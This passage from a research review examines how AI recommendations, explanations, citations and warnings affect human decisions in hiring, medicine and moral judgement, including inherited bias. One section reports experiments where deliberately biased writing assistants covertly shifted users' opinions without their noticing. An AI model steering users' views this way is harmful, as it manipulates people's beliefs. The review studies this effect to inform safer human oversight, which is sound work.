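All ratings ran from 1 to 5, so going from the worst rating to the best added 6 points for personality fit, 4.8 for experience and 4 for education. A model without data on personality fit will underrate candidates who would fit in well and overrate those who wouldn't, and only the user can correct these errors.

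| Displayed reasoning | Agreement with the model, same information | Agreement, user has extra information | Accuracy gain from extra information (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

Participants in every group relied less on the model when they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less. The long explanation gave three lines of reasoning instead of one but was no more persuasive than the brief one. The effect of seeing the reasoning persisted even when participants gave their own answer first.

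The loss of 2 to 3 points may overstate the harm. Chen and colleagues measured the gain as accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20. Displayed reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20, because following the model was a good strategy there. Part of the smaller gain could therefore come from a better start rather than worse decisions at the end.

### Judging the reasons by the conclusion

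Even users who look for errors may judge a rationale by whether they like its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral judgements. The researchers showed each of 800 people in the United States one everyday situation, with a picture, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The verdict either matched the view of most people or contradicted it. They left some rationales intact and planted a flaw in the rest. The table shows how many participants reported an error in the reasoning.

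| Reasoning | Verdict matched the majority view | Verdict contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people who agree with a verdict scrutinise the reasoning less. The first row suggests a different explanation. When the verdict contradicted the majority view, 27% of participants reported an error in reasoning that had no planted flaw. Subtracting this row from the others gives increases of 27, 51 and 47 points for the majority verdict, and 21, 55 and 51 for the opposite one. Participants therefore seem to have noticed real flaws about equally well in both cases, but they were readier to call any reasoning faulty when they disliked its conclusion, which is still a double standard. Some of the 27% may have been right, though, because an argument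 for an unpopular verdict can have weaknesses that nobody planted.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. They were also the most common flaw in reasoning from the commercial models the researchers examined, making up 36% to 42% of cases. Those models are all now outdated.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps" to the same reasoning. When the verdict was wrong, 62.3% of participants reported an error in the neutral version, 52.0% in the confident one and 61.5% in the cautious one. Cautious wording made almost no difference here, although the paper recommends it as a way to encourage better judgement. Confident wording made participants less likely to report an error, and the models used words expressing certainty in 23% to 36% of outputs, compared with 4% to 9% for words expressing doubt.

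A confident tone made participants less critical of the model's reasoning but did not increase their agreement with its wrong verdicts, which averaged 2.52 out of 7 with neutral wording and 2.46 with confident wording. Most people can judge an everyday moral situation for themselves, so they can reject a model's verdict even if they miss a flaw in its reasoning. Missing a flaw would probably matter more on a question they could not answer themselves.

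### Reasons that users can check

Explanations clearly helped people in one experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, an entrance exam for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. In the table, "recovery" means a participant rejected the model's wrong answer and chose the right one.

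| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

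The result rests on little evidence. Each group had 20 students, and all saw the same four wrong answers, so the advantage might not extend to other mistakes. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, and one of them is probably a copying error. Further tests support the difference in accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Among 100 other students, those who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 84.2% of right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%, although the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. In a study of 27 students, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation, in words or as a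 heatmap, made the students more confident but no more accurate (49%).

A plausible reason for the difference is that users could check the explanations on the law-school questions. Those questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the passage. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants could not check the facts in an explanation without opening a source.

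This remains a hypothesis, because the two tasks also used different models, and their explanations may have differed in quality. The probabilities differed too, and on the law-school questions the model often assigned very high ones to its wrong answers, which would make them less useful as a warning. A better test would use the same questions, answers and explanations, and vary only whether participants could consult the text that the explanations refer to.

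*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gives the hypothesis some support. In it, 228 screeners decided which of 48 health projects should advance in a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each project, with or without written reasons. When GPT-4 failed a project on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, the reasons made no significant difference to how often screeners followed it. On subjective criteria, where screeners had less to check the reasons against, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when they saw reasons.

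The screeners' click data are consistent with this. Those who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a project overrode its recommendation more often, especially when they could read its written rationale. The researchers did not control how much people clicked, so screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted a recommendation.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes what appears to be a newer version of this study, with the same number of evaluators and the same three conditions. Wright reports that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons made evaluators more likely to follow GPT-4's advice to reject a project, including when an independent expert panel would have let it advance. Because these mistakes were all rejections, they biased the decisions as well as making them less accurate.

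An earlier version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), was less negative. It reports that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than screeners made alone, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. In both versions, reasons increased compliance without improving decisions, but the versions differ on whether reasons removed the benefit of having a recommendation at all. The standard for a good decision is also debatable, since it was a panel's opinion of early ideas and not a known right answer.

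Users who can check the reasons for advice may be better at judging their own answers, even when those answers don't improve. DHInsights, a digital health publication, describes a study in which explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy without significantly improving their diagnoses.

### Arguments for and against

If one-sided reasons make wrong answers more convincing, a model could also present the case against its own answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people arguments for and against an answer raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 7, compared with showing the answer alone. The researchers call this the only format that improved both, but summaries of the reasoning also raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 3.

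To reduce over-reliance, the objections have to be about the AI's answer. In the experiment described earlier, explaining why the AI's choice was better than the user's own did not reduce over-reliance. Such explanations give people a reason to doubt only their own judgment.

Objections also make users doubt right answers, which matters more when the model is more accurate. Participants who saw both sides accepted 67.7% of right answers, compared with 75.0% for those who saw the full trace. With half the answers in the experiment wrong, both groups judged about 60% of all answers correctly. The table shows how the results would change with a better or worse model if each group's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same.

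| Model's accuracy | Full trace | Arguments for and against | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 56% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 72% | 66% | 90% |

People would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be right 90% of the time, so the real losses should be smaller. But a model that always argues each side equally fluently gives users little idea which case is stronger. Palod and colleagues did not test arguments whose length or force matched the evidence behind them.

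## Whether expertise protects against biased advice

Many of the experiments have tested lay people on unfamiliar tasks. Trained professionals might resist biased advice better because their first answers may be more accurate, they may follow advice mainly when it is right, and they may notice when the reasons behind it are bad.

In most medical experiments that compare experienced professionals with beginners, the professionals follow wrong advice less often, but they still follow a lot of it. They seem to do better partly because their first answers are better and partly because they give advice less weight, which can also make them miss useful corrections. There is much less evidence that they can spot a bad reason given for the advice.

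### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

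The researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, but a rough calculation can fill the gap. Suppose a radiologist alone is right with probability p, and switches to a suggestion that differs from their own answer with probability f, whether or not it is right. Their accuracy is then:

with right suggestions: p + (1 − p)f

with wrong suggestions: p(1 − f)

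Subtracting the second line from the first gives f, and p follows from either line.

| Experience | Accuracy, right suggestions | Accuracy, wrong suggestions | Estimated switching (f) | Estimated accuracy alone (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

On these estimates, the most experienced radiologists had better first answers and switched less often. When the suggestion was wrong, better first answers alone would have raised their accuracy from 20% to only 29%, so most of their advantage came from switching less often. The calculation assumes that the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally difficult.

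Experience also reduced bias in the strict sense. When the AI suggested too high a category, it raised the least experienced radiologists' ratings by 4.0 on the paper's measure, compared with 1.2 for the most experienced. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions that these results do not carry over directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared readings made with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the least experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% with the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

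All three groups did about equally well without advice, so the most experienced readers' advantage must have come from how they treated it. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and rejecting false alarms shows good judgement only if the same readers accept correct ones. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found no significant difference in errors between more and less experienced participants.

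Long experience did not protect the readers in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) from an AI tool's errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool.

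The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect from those in the aneurysm study. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked when they worked alone, and 39% when they used the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the tool, even though it displayed three false prompts.

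Readers may take an unmarked area as a sign that it is healthy, which would explain both results. They would miss more of the cancers the tool misses, but raise fewer false alarms of their own. Their decisions with the tool would then lean towards "healthy", even though the tool made as many false alarms as misses in this set.

### Instructions and descriptions

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared clinicians with lay people in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. In 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 lay people read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. They chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so an unbiased group would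 call the police equally often for each race and religion.

Some participants decided without advice, while others received advice from an unbiased or a biased version of GPT-2, an early language model. Training on just 2,000 short example sentences made the biased version recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("you should call for police help") or a description that flagged the call for risk of violence.

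The table gives odds ratios. A value of 1.54 means that the odds of calling the police were 54% higher for an African-American man than for a white man.

| Participants | Comparison | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians | Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts | African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
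| Non-experts | Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Biased instructions made both groups biased to a similar degree. This is compounding, even though neither group showed a significant bias without advice. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating a man's race outright may have put participants on their guard, so a subtler cue might have revealed that they were already biased.

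Descriptions did not produce a significant bias in either group. That alone doesn't prove that the wording mattered, because a significant result and a nonsignificant one can differ very little. A direct comparison of the odds ratios for instructions and descriptions shows a statistically significant difference for religion in both groups, but not for race in either group.

However, people clearly gave less weight to advice that described a risk than to advice that recommended an action. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, while a biased flag describing the risk had no significant effect. Descriptions also weakened the unbiased model's influence. Its instructions multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, but its flags multiplied them by only 1.57 and had no significant effect on non-experts. Describing a risk may therefore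 protect people from a biased model partly by making them less responsive to any model.

The clinicians' training may have helped them little because the choice between police and medical help is only partly medical. The policy experts described earlier were working in their own field, but they also stayed close to GPT-4's list of topics.

### Explanations that expose a biased model

An explanation of an AI prediction should help an expert most when it reveals an obviously bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The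 Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, but fell when they saw predictions from deliberately biased models. The explanations highlighted the parts of an image that had influenced the model, so they should have revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they drew attention to irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet they did not help clinicians recover from the "serious decline in performance".

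A highlighted area shows where the evidence a model used is located, but not how the model used it. A clinician who sees a highlight in an odd place can conclude either that the model is wrong or that it has detected something subtle.

Explanations appeared to work much better in a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI ratings, then with the ratings and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw these altered ratings before deciding, they followed 36% of them without heatmaps and 18% with heatmaps. When they gave their own rating first, they changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 34% of cases without heatmaps and 17% with them.

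The heatmaps may not explain all of the improvement. They always came in the last round, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and had more chance to become suspicious of the AI. The researchers also altered the ratings rather than the model itself, so the heatmaps may still have reflected the model's original assessment and pointed readers back towards the right answer. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the explanations came from models that were themselves biased.

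Experience helped somewhat in Pesapane's study. Without heatmaps, the least experienced radiologists followed 42% of the altered ratings they saw first, compared with 30% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people.

### Physicians trained to use AI

Expertise in AI, as distinct from medicine, might help physicians judge how much weight to give a model's advice. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources.

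Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
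| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in them, which would be a large effect given that physicians were free to ignore the advice.

The trial shows that AI training did not make physicians immune to errors. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training made them more resistant. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 28-point fall combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 14 points lower than those with error-free advice, only half of the fall would be harm in the sense used here.

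The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below what participants achieved without AI. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do.

### How much weight experts give to advice

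The best evidence that experts can weigh advice well comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They could then change each answer after seeing one from a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, which cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

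Dermatologists who were initially wrong switched to correct advice 64% of the time, and those who were initially right switched to incorrect advice 35% of the time. The lay people in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment switched about equally often in both cases. The dermatologists were therefore much better than the lay people at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, although the tasks and models were too different to attribute this to expertise alone.

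The physicians would still have done better by copying the model. The published counts imply that its answers were right in 87.5% of cases, about 5 percentage points more than the physicians' final answers. The physicians rejected 61 useful corrections and accepted 17 harmful ones, so they erred mainly by giving the advice too little weight. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts, including physicians, are the most prone to do so.

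More accurate experts can be right to give advice less weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They fell into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and their reliance on the AI was 0.06 lower with each step up, or 0.18 lower in the top band than in the bottom. If the least experienced experts were as precise as the AI and gave its advice the justified weight of 0.50, the most experienced would give it 0.32. That would be right if they were about twice as precise. The study reports how reliance changed with experience but not how accuracy did, so it can't show whether the more experienced experts weighted the advice better.

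The same experiment also shows why a single measure of performance can mislead. With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But a laboratory deciding whether a sample is suitable for DNA sequencing mainly needs to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of it. On that question, the experts switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch was wrong in 38 of those cases and right in 29.

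### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Before giving their final answers, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged whether each cited passage supported the system's answer. The table covers cases where either the physician's first answer or the system's answer was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
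|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The physicians had some ability to spot weak support. They judged at least one citation supportive in 71% of cases where the advice was right and in 48% of cases where it was wrong. But once they thought a citation supported the advice, they switched to it almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

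Chanda and colleagues argue that citations can make a wrong answer look well founded, particularly when the cited passage is about the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the answer. The results are consistent with this, but the physicians saw the answer before they rated the citations, so those it had already persuaded may have rated the citations more generously. The researchers acknowledge that they did not experimentally vary the quality of citations, and that the 65% figure comes from only 23 decisions.

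Relying on citations that seemed to support the system's answer was also a good policy overall. When physicians disagreed with the system but thought its citations supported it, the system was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. When they saw no support, the system was still right twice as often as the physician, but physicians switched to its answer in only a quarter of those cases. Doubting every citation would have prevented some harmful switches, but also many more useful ones.

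Seeing a model's reasoning did not help physicians diagnose rare blood diseases much either in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025). After a biased response from a language model, physicians' second attempts at a diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not change this. The result is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because a physician who sensibly ignored bad advice would also have stayed the same. Physicians tended to rate the biased responses neutrally or negatively, so many of them probably noticed a problem. But when the disease is rare, a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

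## Biases that stay after the assistance ends

A professional who accepts a model's wrong suggestion makes a mistake on that case. If they also learn the model's systematic errors, they will repeat them on later cases, even without the model. These learned errors are called inherited biases.

### Inherited bias, lost skill and persuasion

Suppose the teacher who gives essays 10 marks too many works for a year with the model that gives 20 too many. When the school withdraws the model, her own marks are 15 too high, so she has picked up 5 marks of bias from it. If the school then buys an unbiased model and she gives its advice a weight of 0.4, the joint bias will be 0.6 × 15 = +9, instead of the +6 it would have been if she had never used the biased model.

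If her marks had stayed 10 too high on average but become more erratic, she would have lost skill instead. People who stop practising a task may make more mistakes or fall back on old habits, but there is no particular reason for their mistakes to resemble the model's.

Persuasion is different because it changes the standard she applies. If the model convinced her that originality matters more than grammar, her marks would change, perhaps permanently, but whether the new marks were wrong would depend on which standard one accepts.

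Glickman and Sharot found a drift in users' first answers that resembles inherited bias. But the users kept receiving advice between those answers, so the drift doesn't show how much of the bias would remain once the advice stopped.

### An advisor that misjudged one kind of image

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a fictitious disease. Participants looked at images of 2,500 dark and light cells and diagnosed the disease when most of the cells were dark. The colours were reversed for half the participants, but this description uses the first version throughout. Everyone had to pass a practice round before starting.

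A simulated AI displayed "positive" or "negative" above each image. In the first two experiments, it labeled 50 of 60 images correctly but wrongly labeled the ten images with 40% dark cells "positive", although light cells were clearly in the majority. The table shows how often participants misclassified the 40% images.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (169 students) | advised | 22% | none |
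| 1 | alone | 7% | none |
| 2 (199 adults) | advised, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 (197 adults) | advised, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | alone, then advised | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, people who had received the advice still made more than three times as many of these errors after it stopped as people who had never had it. About 45% of the extra errors remained (13 of 29 percentage points). In Experiment 3, about 87% remained, measured against the other group's first phase, and the fall when the advice stopped was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). This doesn't prove that the errors stayed constant, but most of them evidently remained.

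It is unclear why so much more of the bias remained in Experiment 3. The advice there was wrong about a larger share of the images (10 of 40 instead of 10 of 60), which may be the reason, but the two experiments also differed in their instructions and in the length of the second phase.

Users extended the AI's bias to images they had not seen before. The second phase of Experiment 2 included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these images in the direction of its bias, while people who had always worked alone classified 43% that way. In Experiment 3 the figures were 74% and 53%.

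Users differed widely around these averages. In the second phase of Experiment 3, the standard deviation of their error rates was 38 percentage points. It would have been about 15 if every user had the same 33% chance of misclassifying each of the ten images. Some users must have repeated the AI's mistake on most of the images, while many others rarely or never did.

Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In Experiment 2, 58% of the advised group said they had detected errors in its advice, and in Experiment 3, 81% of participants did. Practising alone first did not help either. People who began Experiment 3 without advice misclassified 7% of the 40% images, then 37% once they received it, as many as those who had advice from the start. Practising on other images apparently does not protect people in the way that answering each case before seeing the advice on it does.

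### A learned rule or a slow return to careful looking

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. Users may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels, or they may have got used to reading the label instead of examining the image and needed time to start looking carefully again.

The AI called images with 30% dark cells negative and images with 40% positive, so all its labels fit a simple rule of diagnosing the disease whenever more than about 35% of the cells are dark. A user who learned that rule would misclassify the 40% images and would also call the evenly split images positive, as many users did.

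Vicente and Matute lean towards this explanation. If the errors came only from slow readjustment, they should have declined steadily as users worked alone in Experiment 3, but they remained high. Users' bias on the evenly split images also suggests that they had learned something general.

The errors on the mirror-image cases also count against carelessness as the only explanation. Images with 60% dark cells are about as hard to judge as those with 40%, so a user who wasn't looking carefully should have misclassified both kinds. But after the advice stopped, users' errors all leaned one way. They misclassified only 1% to 2% of the 60% images, slightly fewer than people who had not yet seen any advice or never would (3% to 4%). Both explanations may still be partly right, because a user who glances at an image may fall back on the label that similar images used to have.

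A better test would add an advisor that is wrong equally often but in no consistent direction, for example about five images with 40% dark cells and five with 60%. Users would have the same reason to stop looking carefully, but they would not learn a different threshold from the labels. If slow readjustment explains the errors, both groups should make about the same number of mistakes once they work alone. If users learn a rule, only those with the consistently wrong advisor should keep favoring one answer. Researchers could also give some users a few minutes of unrelated counting before the second phase, to get them looking carefully again without telling them anything about the threshold.

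In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-phase experiment with 86 medical students, half of whom received the AI's advice. The task required no medical knowledge, but the researchers thought medical students might take a diagnostic task more seriously than the general public. The students were just as susceptible to the AI's bias. Those who used the AI misclassified 35% of the critical images while receiving its advice and 26% afterwards, compared with 1% in both phases for the control group. They classified 76% of the evenly split images in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 39% in the control group.

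On all the other images, students who had used the AI made almost no errors when they later worked alone, while the control group made errors on about 2%. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a small improvement in skill from the AI's correct advice. The same bias could equally explain it, because a student who has become readier to answer "positive" will misclassify more negative images but fewer positive ones. In the 2023 experiments, most of the unadvised participants' other errors were on positive images, where such a shift would help.

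Users could learn something useful from a real model. To tell better judgment from a shifted threshold, an experimenter would need to check whether accuracy improved on difficult images of both kinds.

### Warning users about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute tested an obvious remedy, telling people that the AI can be wrong. In the first of three experiments, they told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. In the other two experiments, they gave one group a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3 added a group that read the same warning but never received recommendations from the AI. The table shows how often participants misclassified the images that the AI always got wrong.

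| Experiment | Information about the AI | With advice | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | none | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | none | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | none | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | general warning, never advised | 4% | 6% |

The paper concludes that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. The averages fit that conclusion, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. In that experiment, only the "20% wrong" and no-information groups differed significantly, and only on the second half of the images shown with wrong advice. After the advice stopped, the three groups did not differ significantly.

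Together, the experiments give stronger evidence that warnings in general reduce inherited bias than they do separately. In Experiment 3, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly after the advice ended either. But if "20% wrong" counts as the warning in Experiment 1, the warned group made fewer of the AI's errors afterwards in all three experiments, by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the combined difference at about 12 points, with a standard error of about 3, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

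Warnings did not remove the bias. Only Experiment 3 shows how much remained, because it included people who never received advice. Their error rate in the second phase was 6%, so the AI's advice had raised the error rate by 18 percentage points in unwarned users and 9 in warned users. The warning apparently halved the inherited bias. While the advice was still on the screen, the warning had reduced the extra errors only from 31 points to 28.

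There was also little sign that warnings protected users from the AI's bias on the evenly split images. In Experiment 1, people classified 54% of these images in the direction of the bias without any information and 45% after reading "20% wrong". In Experiment 2, the figures were 66% without a warning and 59% with one. Neither difference was significant. A warning may lead users to check the images, but checking only helps when an image has a right answer.

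A warning like "20% wrong" may work by reminding users to look at the image, which they could do well when they tried. The message does not seem to have worked by giving people a more accurate idea of the AI's error rate, which was 17%. People who received no figure estimated 22%, those who read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who read "80% correct" estimated 35%. People who received no figure therefore had the most accurate estimate, but they also followed the most wrong advice.

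Vicente and Matute also asked whether users would resist some biases more than others. In Experiment 1, participants followed the AI more often when it wrongly diagnosed the disease than when it wrongly ruled it out, perhaps because a missed disease seemed more serious. The difference was in the same direction in the later experiments but was not significant. The participants were not clinicians and faced no consequences for either kind of error, so this was a weak test of how doctors would react.

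Finally, the task was so easy that users who ignored the AI completely would still have classified almost every image correctly, so a warning could hardly do harm. In a harder task, a warning might lead them to reject correct advice that they needed. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 experiment in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

### Writing with a biased assistant

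Warnings failed in the second of two experiments on AI writing assistants that Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues at Cornell University published in *Science Advances*. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch, described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph answering the question "Is social media good for society?" People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and they were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

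*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first of the two newer experiments, in which 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed, which they could accept by pressing tab. Each suggestion was about 24 words long and written to favour testing. A second group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a control group wrote without help.

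On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The suggestions had more effect than the list of arguments. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions, so copying the assistant's words can't fully explain the shift.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, used GPT-4 and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, and fracking for oil and gas. The researchers had recorded each person's views weeks earlier. Participants who wrote with a biased assistant shifted their views towards its position, while the control group's views did not change. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others immediately afterwards.

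By the definitions used here, this is closer to persuasion than to inherited bias, because there is no correct opinion on the death penalty to measure error against. It is unusual persuasion, though, in that most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Several differences could explain why warnings helped with the tissue images but not with the essays. A warned user diagnosing images can look at the cells and apply the rule from the instructions, while a warned writer can consult only their own opinion, which may already have shifted. To correct for the assistant's influence, the writer would need to know what they thought before using it. The earlier survey recorded the participants' opinions, but they may not have remembered them accurately.

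The tissue advice also stayed separate from the user's own judgment, as a coloured label above the image. A writing assistant's suggestions influence what the user writes, and writing can change attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their views to match what they had written, infer their views from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to remember. The experiments were not designed to show which of these happened, but in all three cases a warning about the assistant comes too late or addresses the wrong thing, because the reasons now feel like the user's own.

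The two sets of results also differ less than they first appear to. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the warning barely reduced errors while the advice was visible. Most of its apparent benefit came afterwards, when users judged from the image alone.

An experimenter could test whether checking matters by having people write with a biased assistant about a factual question, such as whether a country's crime rate has risen. Half would see the official figures before giving their final view. If warnings helped only those who saw the figures, the ability to check would probably explain the difference. To test the other explanation, the experimenter could show the biased arguments to some writers as separate labels and to others as text to complete.

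### Learning from a model without using it

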